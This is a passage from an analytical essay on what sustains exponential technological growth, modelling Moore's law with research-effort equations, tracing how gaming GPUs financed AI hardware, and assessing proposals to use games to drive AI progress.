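Kelly's objection shows that exponential growth can start without a shared expectation, but it is weaker evidence about what keeps growth going. In 1965 one company could do much of the chipmaking process itself. By the 1990s each new process depended on many specialized suppliers, who had a greater need to coordinate their schedules. Kelly's conclusion is close to this view, since he thinks physics fixes the direction of progress while economics sets its speed.

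Later events support the physical side of his argument. Intel planned to introduce its 10-nanometer process around 2016 and had strong reasons to keep to that schedule, but it didn't reach volume production until 2019. A roadmap can coordinate only those improvements that are feasible.

### How much research each doubling took

A company can also stay on schedule by spending more when the work gets harder. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, suggests that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to match the expected pace. If so, Moore's law could look smooth even though the difficulty of progress was much more irregular. Finding out whether progress became harder therefore requires measuring the effort as well as the result.

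Economists often do this with an equation based on the work of Charles Jones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give it as

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β).

Here A is the level of the technology and L is research effort. The exponent λ is below one if researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly research gets harder, as b did in the modified version of Kurzweil's model. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

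growth rate = L^λ / A^β.

In plain terms, progress depends on how much research people do and on how quickly the remaining ideas become harder to find.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that the doubling of chip density known as Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. Since density kept doubling at about the same pace, percentage growth per researcher must have fallen about 18-fold.

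An 18-fold rise over roughly 43 years is about 7% a year. Doubling every two years is a logarithmic rate of 35% a year (or 41% from one year to the next). For the growth rate to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction L^λ / A^β must grow equally fast:

λ × 7% = β × 35%.

With λ = 1, this gives β = 0.2. The returns to research, r, are λ/β, or 35/7 = 5, so 1% more cumulative research effort made chips about 5% denser. If the industry had kept its research effort at twice its actual level from some point on, chips would eventually have been 2⁵, or 32, times as dense as on the original path. That gain equals ten years of progress. Growth would then have returned to its old rate.

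Returns of five are high. A technology that improves 2% a year while its research effort grows 4% a year has returns of only 0.5. The high returns in the research data probably reflect the exploitable property of chips.

The figure is probably somewhat too high, because it includes gains from better lasers, chemistry and other work outside chip research. It also includes any help engineers got from faster computers. If chips that were 1% better raised an engineer's output by 0.3%, the underlying β would have to be 0.5 to give a net value of 0.2.

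Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". By its count, chips had gone through 25 doublings since the early 1970s and were 32 million times as dense. The next doubling would therefore add 32 million times as much density as the first, so the need for many more researchers is unsurprising.

The objection is fair, but it concerns how progress is measured and doesn't change the equation. With β = 0.2, the percentage gain per researcher falls as A^(−0.2), while the absolute gain per researcher rises as A^0.8. Over the 43 years, the percentage gain fell about 18-fold and the absolute gain rose more than 100,000-fold. The percentage gain is the relevant measure for explaining what sustains exponential growth. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, from What's New Under the Sun, reports that the research needed for each improvement has risen in many other fields too.

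### Why growth stayed exponential

Suppose the chip industry had kept its research effort at the level of 1971. With β = 0.2 and an initial growth rate of 35%, the equation gives

A = (1 + 0.2 × 0.35 × t)⁵,

where A starts at 1 and t is in years. After 43 years, chips would have been about 1,000 times as dense as at the start, and growth would have slowed to about 9% a year. In reality, doubling every two years made them about three million times as dense. The difference came from adding researchers.

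Cunningham and colleagues express the same point as an elasticity, which is the percentage increase in the amount of new improvement when the technology gets 1% better and research labor is fixed. If the elasticity is above 1, growth accelerates. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1, the growth rate falls. For chips the elasticity is 1 − β, or 0.8, so they cannot sustain even exponential growth unless research effort keeps rising.

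Research effort kept rising, but only as fast as companies could hire and pay engineers. A chip that is twice as fast doesn't double the number of engineers or make them think twice as fast. While density rose three million-fold, human research effort rose 18-fold. Effort grew at a steady 7% a year, and each 1% increase in effort raised density by 5%, so density grew at a steady 35% a year.

The money for those engineers came largely from selling chips, which raises the question of why the financial loop didn't accelerate. Suppose that price falls in proportion to density, that companies spend a constant share of revenue on research, and that only price affects demand. With a price elasticity of ε, revenue and research then grow in proportion to A^(ε−1), and the growth rate becomes proportional to

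A^(ε−1) / A^0.2 = A^(ε−1.2).

Growth is therefore steady at an elasticity of exactly 1.2, slows below it and accelerates above it. An elasticity of 1.33, the lower figure implied by Brynjolfsson's estimate, would raise the growth rate by about 10% with each doubling of density. Over twenty doublings, growth would become more than six times as fast, which did not happen.

The most likely explanation is that the assumptions fail. The real elasticity varied, engineers' wages rose, and more of the money went to factories. Companies also had little reason to spend everything they could on research. A manufacturer ahead of schedule might be ready before its suppliers were, while one that fell behind could lose its customers. If firms raised spending when they were behind and cut back when they were ahead, the shared expectation would have kept progress close to the expected pace. That fits Yudkowsky's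 suggestion about Intel, but he knew of no easily available data that could test it.

### Researchers who run on the chips they design

In his best-known argument from Moore's law, Yudkowsky removes the human limit on research by supposing that chip engineers are simulated people who run as software on the chips they design. Their customers and the rest of the economy run on the same chips. When chips double in speed, the engineers do two years of thinking in one calendar year.

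The history of chips, he argues in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, fits two different laws equally well. Chips may improve exponentially with calendar time or with the time that researchers spend working. Humans think at a constant speed, so the two have always gone together. If working time is what matters, let y be the total working time that the simulated engineers have experienced, and let e^y be the speed of their chips. Then

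dy/dt = e^y,

and the solution is y = −ln(C − t), which reaches infinity at time C. In the version he gave in 2013, computing speed doubles after 18 months, then after another 9, then after 4.5, and reaches infinity after 36 months in all. He calls this extrapolation naive and uses it only to argue that research would become much faster.

Yudkowsky recalls asking Kurzweil about this, and Kurzweil answering that superintelligent machines would be what kept Moore's law on its usual schedule. This answer treats the schedule as more basic than the work of the people who meet it. Bloom and colleagues' result counts against that view, because the industry kept to its schedule only by increasing its effort 18-fold.

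With a fixed number of researchers, the naive version ignores the fact that chips also get harder to improve. The Jones equation can include this. The table below starts from a two-year doubling time and assumes that researchers get faster chips only after each doubling. It uses λ = 1 and β = 0.2 except where stated.

| Researchers | First four doublings, in months | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
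| Human, effort grows 7% a year | 24, 24, 24, 24 | Steady exponential growth |
| Human, constant effort | 24, 28, 32, 36 | Growth fades |
| Simulated, no added difficulty (β = 0) | 24, 12, 6, 3 | Infinity after 48 months |
| Simulated, β = 0.2 | 24, 14, 8, 5 | Infinity after about 56 months |
| Simulated, β = 0.2, with 12 months of each doubling that nobody can shorten | 24, 19, 16, 14 | Doubling time settles near 12 months |

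If research gets harder by as much as Bloom and colleagues' data imply, the explosion would be delayed by only about eight months. When research effort rises in step with chips, the elasticity discussed earlier increases from 0.8 to 1.8, far above the threshold of one. So Yudkowsky is right that engineers who run on computers are very different from engineers who use them.

The last row shows why factory time is a much stronger objection. A silicon wafer spends about three months in a modern factory. If each doubling needs four consecutive trial runs, it takes at least a year, however fast anyone thinks. Growth would rise from 41% a year to about 100% and then stay there.

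In his 2008 scenario, Yudkowsky avoids this problem by assuming that robots and instruments speed up along with the chips. He discussed the problem at more length in 2013, writing that particle physicists and astronomers already wait for expensive equipment, so thinking faster would mostly leave them more frustrated. But most laboratories close overnight, which suggests that researchers' time is scarcer there than equipment. He also expects that if instruments became the bottleneck, people would invest in faster ones, though he concedes that building new instruments takes longer than writing new software.

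Chip factories run around the clock and their equipment costs billions of dollars, so chipmaking looks more like particle physics than like a laboratory that closes at night. Faster thinkers could learn more from each trial run, simulate more of the process and need fewer runs. The number of runs they could avoid is unknown, but it strongly affects the growth rate. If unavoidable delays were three months per doubling instead of twelve, growth would settle at 16-fold a year.

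Another limit is that, since the mid-2000s, most of the extra computing power in new chips has come from more cores rather than faster ones. More cores would speed up a simulated engineer only if the simulation could spread across many of them. Yudkowsky assumes it could, because brains are highly parallel. Otherwise, better chips would mean more engineers thinking at the same speed. He believes that extra people add much less than extra speed. He notes that Intel has not hired twice as many researchers to produce new chips twice as fast, although research was about 17% of its sales, so it could perhaps have afforded to. Shulman offers another explanation, that Intel may be waiting to build on discoveries made elsewhere.

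Even a workforce that grows only in number could accelerate progress. Suppose doubling the number of researchers raises their combined output by just 41% (λ = 0.5). The historical record then implies β = 0.1. If the workforce doubles with every doubling of the chips, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last.

All these figures extend a relationship measured over an 18-fold increase in research effort to increases many times larger, and they depend on transistors continuing to shrink. Yudkowsky allows for a long pause in progress but points out that simulated researchers would get through it faster. If they ran at 64 times human speed, a pause that would take human researchers ten years would last about eight weeks.

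By 2013 he no longer expected Moore's law to matter much to self-improving AI. He argued that such a system would rewrite its own algorithms or spread to more existing chips before waiting for anyone to build a new factory.

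## How computer games paid for the processors that AI uses

Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations in parallel. Companies developed them to draw images in computer games, and for about twenty years gamers paid for much of their improvement. Their history lets us check all three conditions on one product whose main buyer changed partway through.

### From workstations to a $300 card

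In the 1980s and early 1990s, people who wanted a computer that could draw moving three-dimensional scenes usually bought a workstation from Silicon Graphics. Its founder, Jim Clark, had designed a chip that multiplied the coordinates of objects by small tables of numbers (matrices), which is how a computer rotates an object or shifts the viewpoint. The best machines cost more than $100,000. Film studios, car designers and makers of flight simulators paid that much, but there were few such customers.

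Games brought in far more buyers. Doom, which id Software released in 1993, needed no graphics hardware because its designers kept walls vertical and floors level to simplify the arithmetic. Quake (1996) drew fully three-dimensional scenes that strained the fastest home computers, which gave players a reason to want better hardware.

Former Silicon Graphics engineers started 3dfx in 1994. Its first chips went into arcade machines because the memory they needed was too expensive for home computers. After memory prices collapsed in 1996, 3dfx sold players a graphics card for about $300. A version of Quake for such cards, released in January 1997, ran smoothly at 640 × 480 pixels, nearly five times as many as the 320 × 200 that many players had put up with.

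Nvidia overtook 3dfx within a few years. It ran overlapping design teams so it could release a new product about every six months, while 3dfx fell behind schedule. 3dfx also bought a card manufacturer, which turned the other manufacturers from customers into competitors. In December 2000, Nvidia agreed to buy most of what was left of 3dfx.

The feedback in this market was mainly financial. Better graphics cards allowed more detailed games, those games made older cards inadequate, and sales of replacement cards paid for the next chip. Technical feedback was weak because a faster card did little to help engineers design another one.

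### Pixels, and why neural networks use the same arithmetic

A screen of 1,024 × 768 has 786,432 pixels. Each pixel's color depends on the objects and lights in the scene but rarely on the colors of its neighbors, so a chip can calculate many at once. Doubling the number of arithmetic units nearly doubles the speed if memory can supply the data. This parallelism was the exploitable property of graphics chips, and it became much more valuable when Dennard scaling ended and clock speeds stopped rising.

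The number of arithmetic units in Nvidia's best gaming card doubled twice in four years, from 128 in November 2006 to 512 in November 2010, matching the pace of Moore's law. Graphics work can be done in parallel, so extra transistors made the cards faster. Gamers paid for the chips' design but shared the cost of the factories with other buyers.

A neural network also consists mostly of calculations that can run side by side. In a simple layer, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs:

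yᵢ = f(wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + wᵢₙxₙ).

The x's are the inputs, the w's are weights that training adjusts, and f is a simple function. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs 16.8 million multiplications, and no output depends on any other output in the same layer. Calculating the outputs amounts to multiplying the inputs by a large matrix, much as a graphics chip multiplies coordinates by a small one. The layers have to run in order, but developers feed in many examples at a time, which gives the chip plenty of work to do in parallel.

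General-purpose processors (CPUs) suit this work badly. They are good at complicated sequences of instructions, but their data has to pass through a narrow channel from memory (Hooker, 2020, *The Hardware Lottery*).

### How researchers moved neural networks onto gaming cards

The early researchers had to set up their calculations as graphics tasks. They stored numbers as colors, told the graphics card to draw a rectangle, and read the answer off the picture. Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung ran a neural network this way in 2004 and reported a 20-fold speedup over a CPU. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, which let people program its GPUs in a version of C, an ordinary programming language. CUDA worked on gaming cards, which many students already owned.

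By 2009 a Stanford group was reporting GPU speedups of up to 70-fold, which cut one training run from several weeks to about a day. Such comparisons often pit carefully tuned GPU code against poorly tuned CPU code. When Intel engineers tuned the code for both processors on 14 tasks in 2010, the GPU was only 2.5 times as fast on average. Intel sold CPUs and so had an interest in publishing a low figure, but the GPU's true advantage was probably well below 70-fold.

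The result that persuaded the field came in 2012. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained a network now called AlexNet on 1.2 million photographs from the ImageNet collection. They used two GTX 580 gaming cards, which had launched at about $500 each. For each test photograph, AlexNet chose five of 1,000 possible categories. The correct category was not among the five for 15.3% of photographs, compared with 26.2% for the best rival entry. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, recalled in a talk for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026) that training took about two weeks, but the original paper reports five to six days.

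Also in 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats. A year later, another group did the same job with a small number of GPUs. Hooker says it used four, but the 2013 paper describes three machines with four GPUs each. Either way, a university laboratory could afford an experiment that had recently required a thousand of Google's computers.

### How gamers became a small part of Nvidia's sales

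In the financial year that ended in January 2016, more than three years after AlexNet, Nvidia still sold $2.8 billion of gaming products and $0.3 billion of data-center products. Ten years later, gaming sales were $16.0 billion and data-center sales were $193.7 billion, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Data Center Revenue Reached $193.7 Billion in Fiscal 2026* (2026). Gaming sales had grown by an average of 19% a year and data-center sales by 89%.

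| Quarter ending | Gaming, $ billion | Data centers, $ billion | Data centers' share of all revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2019 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 25% |
| July 2020 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 45% |
| October 2025 | 4.3 | 51.2 | 90% |
| January 2026 | 3.7 | 62.3 | 91% |
| July 2026 | at most 7.2 | 89.0 | 93% |
| October 2026 | at most 8.2 | 107.6 | 93% |

The figures for 2019 and 2020 come from Smith's *NVIDIA Reports Q2 FY2021 Earnings* (2020), which reported that data-center revenue had passed gaming revenue for the first time. Nvidia had just bought Mellanox, a maker of network equipment. Without Mellanox, data-center revenue would have been a little over $1.2 billion, still less than gaming revenue. The figures for October 2025 come from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX and RTX AI PC revenue hits $4.3 billion*, and those for July 2026 from Nvidia (2026).

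In May 2026 Nvidia stopped reporting gaming separately and merged it with workstations, cars and robots into a category called "Edge Computing" (Law, 2026, *NVIDIA Parks PC And Console Gaming Under "Edge Computing"*). The last two gaming figures in the table are totals for that category. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) gives the split for the latest quarter.

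In that quarter Nvidia also spent $9.2 billion on operating expenses, including research. That was more than all its revenue outside data centers, so gamers' spending could no longer cover these expenses even if every dollar were profit. Gaming sales had supported Nvidia until AI sales were large enough to take over. Whether AI buyers will keep paying depends on AI investment as a whole.

### Where a 5,000-fold gain came from

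The best single chip that Nvidia sold for running neural networks became about 5,000 times as fast between 2012 and 2024. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, divides the gain into five factors, which multiply to 4,800:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Equivalent doublings | Can engineers repeat it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower-precision numbers | 32 | 5.0 | Twice more at most |
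| Specialized instructions | 12.5 | 3.6 | Hardly at all |
| Smaller transistors | 3 | 1.6 | Yes, but slowly |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 1.0 | Perhaps once or twice |
| Larger chips | 2 | 1.0 | Yes, at a proportional cost |

**Lower precision** helped most. The 2012 chip used 32-bit numbers because graphics needed them, but neural networks work well with much less precise ones. Halving the number of bits cuts the energy of a multiplication to about a quarter, because every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, as in long multiplication. Nvidia has gone from 32 bits to 16, 8 and now 4. In his 2026 talk, Dally said that better ways of choosing and scaling the range can make 4-bit numbers about as accurate as 6-bit ones. But only two halvings remain before a number has a single bit, and each reduces accuracy.

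**Specialized instructions** reduced the energy spent on overhead. Fetching and decoding one instruction, together with its data, takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while a single multiplication and addition takes 1.5, so at first about 95% of the energy went to this overhead. In 2017 Nvidia added units called tensor cores, in which one instruction does 64 multiplications and 64 additions, and overhead fell to about a fifth of the total energy. It is now about 11%, so eliminating the rest would improve efficiency by little more than a tenth.

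Smaller transistors probably mattered more than the threefold gain Dally credits them with. That figure measures only the rise in performance per watt, but smaller transistors also made room for the specialized units and other improvements in the table, so the factors aren't independent. Each half of Nvidia's 2024 Blackwell processor has nearly 15 times as many transistors as the whole 2012 chip.

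The chip can skip zeros only if two of every four weights in the network are zero, and developers don't always supply such a network. The factor of two for larger chips comes from Blackwell's second piece of silicon. Dally remarks that Nvidia "kind of cheated" by counting the pair as one GPU. His slides also give only a 1,250-fold gain in energy efficiency, which means the newer chip uses about four times as much power.

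The headline figure also compares 32-bit calculations with 4-bit ones. The gain is about 600-fold with 16-bit numbers and no skipped zeros, which is closer to how developers trained most models in those years. For 32-bit calculations, it is about 20-fold, or one doubling about every three years. For scientists who need precise numbers, these chips have therefore improved more slowly than Moore's law.

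The growth was also uneven. By Dally's figures, performance rose about 50% a year from 2012 to 2016, jumped sixfold in 2017 with the tensor cores, and then doubled about once a year. The growth rate rose when Nvidia began designing for AI, but much of the rise came from gains that Nvidia can make only once.

Nvidia's *Heeding Huang's Law* similarly argues that each new processor now requires fresh inventions, whereas engineers could once rely on shrinking transistors. In 2024 Dally expected better number formats, more skipped zeros and less movement of data to bring roughly another tenfold gain, enough for a little over three years of annual doubling. Doug Burger of Microsoft was more optimistic in *How AI Can Keep Accelerating After Moore's Law* (Simonite, 2017). He pointed to how much computation a cockroach does on very little energy, and concluded that AI could have decades of scaling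 left. His example shows that much more efficient computing is possible, but it doesn't give engineers a method they can apply repeatedly to achieve it.

Developers can, however, keep adding GPUs. Dally estimates that the computation used to train a leading model grew 10 million-fold from 2012 to 2024. A 5,000-fold gain per chip accounts for part of this growth, and running many chips in parallel supplied the remaining factor of 2,000. This uses the same property that made graphics chips improve, since independent calculations can be spread over more chips as well as over more units on one chip. But the chips have to exchange results, and each extra chip costs about as much as the last.

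### Would AI chips have come without gamers?

Hooker argues that neural networks won a "hardware lottery", her term for when a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by the end of the 1980s, and researchers had already argued that neural networks needed massively parallel machines, but the field did not widely accept deep networks until GPUs made them practical.

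Several groups built specialized chips for neural networks in the late 1980s and 1990s, but the chips had no consumer market to pay for repeated improvement. Thinking Machines, which made a highly parallel computer called the Connection Machine, went bankrupt after its military research funding ran out. By Hooker's figures, a new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million to develop, which is $3 to $8 each across ten million gaming cards but $30,000 to $80,000 each across a thousand research machines. The failures of these early projects are some of the best evidence that an exploitable property can't sustain accelerating returns without demand.

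Hardware can't explain the whole delay, though. Fast, cheap chips in 1992 would not have produced AlexNet in 1993, because AlexNet also relied on newer training methods and on ImageNet, which appeared only in 2009. In his 2026 talk, Dally compares algorithms and data to fuel and air waiting for a spark, which GPUs supplied. He works for a company that sells GPUs, so he has an interest in crediting them, but his own dates put suitable data in the second half of the 2000s.

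AlexNet's two gaming cards had about the same peak speed as 15 good desktop CPUs of the time. Google had far more CPUs than that, so a rich company could probably have trained AlexNet on CPUs in 2012 if anyone there had thought it worthwhile. A university group might have had to wait for prices to fall. As a rough estimate, if the price of CPU computing halved every two to three years, CPUs would take about 7 to 10 years to overcome a tenfold disadvantage, and 3 to 4 years to overcome the 2.5-fold disadvantage that Intel measured.

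Money could have shortened the wait once the method had proved itself. Training computation grew about 3.8-fold a year after 2012, so at that rate a tenfold handicap amounts to a delay of less than two years. By 2015 Google was also running the TPU, a chip it had designed for AI rather than graphics, in its data centers. Demand for AI could clearly fund its own hardware once its value was obvious. But Google designed the TPU after GPUs had shown what neural networks could do, so it is weak evidence about whether anyone would have paid for such chips earlier.

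A delay of several years therefore seems more plausible than one of several decades. In *The Hidden partner*, Benghozi and Simon (2026) call games a "technological catalyst" for AI, partly because of the demand for GPUs. That description seems right if it means games made AI's progress earlier and cheaper. But their evidence is historical and descriptive, so it can't show that AI would have failed without games.

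The same lottery may now be holding back other ideas. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips tuned for transformers, the design behind most language models, could lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as models that produce text by gradually refining a whole passage. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, a design for recognizing images that runs reasonably well on CPUs but very poorly on GPUs. Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have done better on suitable chips, and claims about the lottery usually face this difficulty.

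*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can also shape hardware, by writing software that creates a market for new kinds of chip. Nvidia's record partly supports this. Its early GPUs suited neural networks by luck, but it later changed their number formats and instructions specifically for AI. In 2020 Hooker predicted that chips would soon support more ways of compressing networks. They now handle very short numbers well, but they can skip zeros only when the zeros follow a regular pattern. All these changes favored neural networks, which were already succeeding. Hooker notes that new hardware pays off only if it is used for more than three years, so chipmakers have good reason to wait until an idea has succeeded on someone else's chips.

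## Game design and entertainment as proposed drivers of AI

Gamers helped AI by accident, because the graphics chips they bought turned out to suit neural networks. Some researchers and designers also hoped to use games to advance AI deliberately. Games can serve as a market where players pay for better AI, a training ground where AI systems practise cheaply, or a benchmark for their capabilities. Only a market can finance AI as chip buyers financed Moore's law, and the two boldest proposals, from 2000 and 2010, both depended on such a market.

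### The case that games need human-level AI

By 2000, AI had many practical successes, but hardly anyone was trying to build a machine with the full range of human abilities. In *Human-level AI's Killer Application*, Laird and van Lent (2000) blamed this on a lack of demand. For almost every application, a specialized program was cheaper and easier to build than a general one. A bank that wants to detect fraud, for example, doesn't need software that can also hold a conversation.

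John Laird and Michael van Lent, both at the University of Michigan, had first worked on AI for military training. Training four pilots for an attack mission can take more than twenty aircraft, and staffing all the simulators with people costs too much. Laird's group and others therefore wrote software pilots, which in 1997 flew simulated missions without human help. But researchers had to pay for expensive simulators and learn military doctrine, and much of the funding was for finished systems rather than research.

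Laird and van Lent proposed computer games with virtual worlds, such as Quake and The Sims, as a driver of AI research. A game cost $49.95, experts on it were easy to find, and these games tested more abilities than chess. An enemy in Quake should notice a player standing against a bright doorway but not one hiding in the dark. A partner should understand speech and adapt to the player's style. Laird and van Lent saw the most promise in supporting characters such as shopkeepers, which could only recite canned replies. To play a human role convincingly, a shopkeeper would need to combine language, common sense, planning and realistic movement.

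Laird and van Lent expected competition to lead game studios to fund advances in AI. Studios released thousands of games a year, most after nine months to two years of work, so an improvement that sold one game would quickly spread to others. Laird and van Lent thought the race for better graphics "seems to have run its course" and that AI would be the next selling point. They thought consoles might have dedicated AI processors within five years.

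Their own figures suggest why this was optimistic. They had built a Quake II opponent that set ambushes and predicted players' moves by working out what it would do in their place. It needed more than 800 rules but only 10% of an ordinary PC processor's power, so the main constraint was the labor of writing rules. Yet they assumed a company could spend at most one person-year on a game's AI, and admitted that research funding was scarce. Even if 2,000 games a year each received a person-year, most of that work would go into solving the same few problems again for each game.

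### What players took for intelligence

Better AI never became the main selling point of games. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Electric Dreams, Part 1* attributes this partly to a lesson that Jaime Griesemer and Chris Butcher, two designers of the shooting game Halo, described at the 2002 Game Developers Conference. When they doubled an enemy's health, playtesters said it seemed more intelligent. Players were judging intelligence by difficulty, which a designer can raise by changing one number.

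This account is second-hand and gives no figures, and Halo's designers had also put a lot of work into enemy behavior, so it doesn't prove that players were indifferent to intelligence. An enemy that dies in a second has no time to do anything clever, so extra health may just have let players see behavior that was already there. But studios had little reason to pay for human-level opponents if a sturdier enemy with a few good tactics satisfied most customers.

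Smarter software was also risky. Rock Paper Shotgun points out that players remember the one time a character walked into a wall better than the many times it behaved sensibly, and streaming now shows such mistakes to a large audience. Better graphics were a safer investment, and customers could see the improvement in an advertisement. Laird was still saying "we are topping out on the graphics" about five years after his original forecast, a few months before the PlayStation 3 went on sale.

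The money went mostly to content. In *Moore's Wall* (2006), the game designer Raph Koster reports that game budgets had risen 22-fold in twelve years after inflation, or about 29% a year, while the amount of data in a game had risen between 40-fold and 150-fold. Games did use a lot of computing for a kind of AI. In Koster's online games, finding paths around obstacles took up 40% of the processor's work. But by Laird and van Lent's own argument, narrow problems like path-finding don't require general intelligence.

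Laird and van Lent noticed that people were turning to online games because computer-controlled characters were so poor, and took this as a sign of demand for better ones. But players who did want human-level opponents could find people to play against online at almost no cost. According to Koster, 90% of online players were playing Counter-Strike, in which teams of people fight each other.

### Peake's "Moore's law for AI"

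Alex Peake, founder of the small game company Primer Labs, proposed a different market, in which people would pay for games that made them smarter. He presented the idea at the Humanity+ meeting at Caltech on 4–5 December 2010. The programme published by ASIM, a group interested in moving minds to other hardware, lists him in the session on AI and intelligence enhancement.

The transcript of the talk is rough and has gaps, but the main argument is clear. Peake starts with autocatalytic reactions, which are chemical reactions sped up by their own products. He thinks AI with human-level abilities could work this way, and so could "strong intelligence amplification", meaning tools that greatly increase what people can learn and do. His model for such tools is the Primer in Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age*, an interactive book that educates a girl through a story that adapts to her.

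Peake's precedent is the rise of 3dfx, whose graphics cards improved quickly once games had created a market for them. By 2010, Peake says, game characters looked almost real but were like "models with no brains", so intelligence should come next. He gives three steps:

| Step | In 3D graphics | In Peake's proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploitable property | Many processors can draw one picture together | AI makes learning games possible, and many developers and parallel chips improve them |
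| Insatiable demand | Players want more realistic worlds | People want to become smarter, and education is apparently ten times as large a market |
| Prophecy | Quake was the hit that created the market | Someone has to make a hit learning game |

In Peake's feedback loop, learning games make children smarter, and those children grow up to make better games and better AI, which teach the next children more effectively. He compares this to sexual reproduction because both humans and AI would shape each new generation. He expects AI mentors to displace standardized education. He also worries about how much authority parents should give these mentors, and whether children will love computers more than people.

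The idea may not have been entirely Peake's. Just before the three steps, the transcript mentions "Jessie Shell", presumably the game designer Jesse Schell, and continues "He points out a Moore's law for Ai." This could mean that the phrase or the three steps came from Schell, or that neither did, if the transcriber missed a sentence. *Can AI Games Create Super-Intelligent Humans*, which destinyland posted on the technology forum Slashdot in July 2011, is a somewhat better record. It summarizes an article by Peake and attributes the feedback loop to him without mentioning Schell, but it doesn't establish who first used the phrase.

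### Testing Peake's three steps

Peake's exploitable property is the weakest part of the analogy. Engineers could keep speeding up graphics chips by adding arithmetic units, but in 2010 nobody knew of a similar way to make a game character a better teacher. A character that follows hand-written rules gives the same answers on a chip with twice as many processors, only faster. Developers who share their work can add more lessons, but each lesson takes new effort.

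People want to learn, but that may not create demand for games. One Slashdot reader objected that hit games such as World of Warcraft and FarmVille succeed by exploiting people's sense of reward, while children soon tire of games that teach arithmetic. Koster's theory that games are fun because players are learning suggests a reply. The AI researcher Julian Togelius similarly calls a well-designed game "an extremely well-designed machine for pedagogy" in Seufert's interview *AI and video games (with Julian Togelius)*.

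But a game mainly teaches people to play that game. Some studies find that action games improve attention, but a large 2018 review by the psychologist Giovanni Sala and colleagues found that video-game training had little or no effect on general cognitive ability. A game can teach a specific skill, such as programming, if players have to practise it, but Peake's loop requires players to become better at inventing AI.

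The loop would also be slow. Another Slashdot reader pointed out that each round takes decades, because the children have to grow up. Suppose a ten-year-old player becomes a developer at 25, and each generation makes games that teach twice as well as the last. The games would then improve by 4.7% a year, compared with 41% for Moore's law. To match Moore's law, each generation's games would have to teach about 180 times as well as the last.

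Adults could complete a round much faster by learning to program in a year or two. But this would mainly add programmers rather than make each one smarter, and the history of chips suggests that extra researchers alone give steady growth at best. The same reader's more serious objection was that an AI that teaches better than humans would have to be nearly as smart as they are, so it could probably improve AI directly without waiting for its students.

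The "prophecy" resembles the shared expectation that kept chipmakers on schedule, but chip suppliers could see that the previous steps had worked. Quake was also fun without a graphics card, so it could become a hit before better hardware arrived, whereas a game that depends on a brilliant AI mentor has little appeal until the mentor exists.

Stephenson himself put less faith in the technology. According to *A tip from Neal Stephenson* (Willison, 2024), when someone who wanted to build the Primer asked him what to get right, he answered, "Kids need to get answers from humans who love them."

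### What happened to Code Hero

Peake tried to make the hit himself with Code Hero, a 3D game designed to teach schoolchildren to program by having them write code inside it. EdSurge's *Code Hero Founder Under Fire for Kickstarter Spat* (2012) reports that 7,459 people backed it on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in February 2012, and that Peake had promised to finish in six months. They pledged $170,954, and his target was $100,000. Engadget's *Code Hero* (2012) reports that he raised another $30,000 on his own website. He promised to use the extra money to add a multiplayer world and make a documentary about crowdfunding.

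He missed the release date in August 2012 and several later ones. By December some backers were considering legal action, and Peake replied that the game was "not dead", according to PC Gamer's *Code Hero creator responds to abandonware allegations*. In Engadget's *Code Hero, one year later* (2013), he said that the money had run out a year earlier, about six months after the campaign. The gaming site Cliqist (2015) lists several early test versions in 2013, a beta that December and a last Kickstarter update in April 2014. When Cliqist checked again in December 2015, Peake had added the remark "a game can only teach so much" to the game's website. He never released a finished version.

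The failure is stronger evidence about one small studio than about learning games in general. About $200,000 pays for two or three developers for a year, and Peake had promised a multiplayer game on top of the original plan. The backers paid an average of $23 each, so there was some demand for a game that taught programming.

Other companies did better. Minecraft and Roblox are both enormous hits, and many children have learned some programming by modifying Minecraft or building games in Roblox. The two produced many new game makers, but their profits didn't finance the main advances in AI, and those advances didn't come from a generation of players trained by games. This suggests that a hit that teaches players to program isn't enough to start Peake's loop.

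### Games as a training ground

Togelius, a professor at New York University, argues that games can drive AI even if players don't buy smarter software. He first planned to develop learning programs for robots. But a robot may need thousands of attempts at each task, and 10,000 attempts of three minutes each take three weeks, even if nothing breaks. A game can run many times faster than real time, on as many computers as a researcher can afford.

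Video games also require a wide range of abilities. Super Mario Bros. requires quick reactions and planning, StarCraft requires decisions with incomplete information, and Civilization requires plans that take hours to produce results. Togelius concludes that games as a whole test nearly every form of intelligence except the kind used in bodily movement, and that they are the best domain for developing and testing general AI.

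The game-playing systems of the 2010s showed how useful a simulated world can be. DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, trained neural networks to play dozens of Atari games from screen pixels, with about 38 days of play for each game. In 2016 its AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. OpenAI's system for the team game Dota 2 beat the reigning world champions in 2019 after ten months of training that included about 45,000 years of play.

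Neither a human nor a company using robots could accumulate 45,000 years of practice. But these systems learned narrow skills. AlphaGo could not play StarCraft, and Togelius sees no transfer of skill between Super Mario Bros. and chess.

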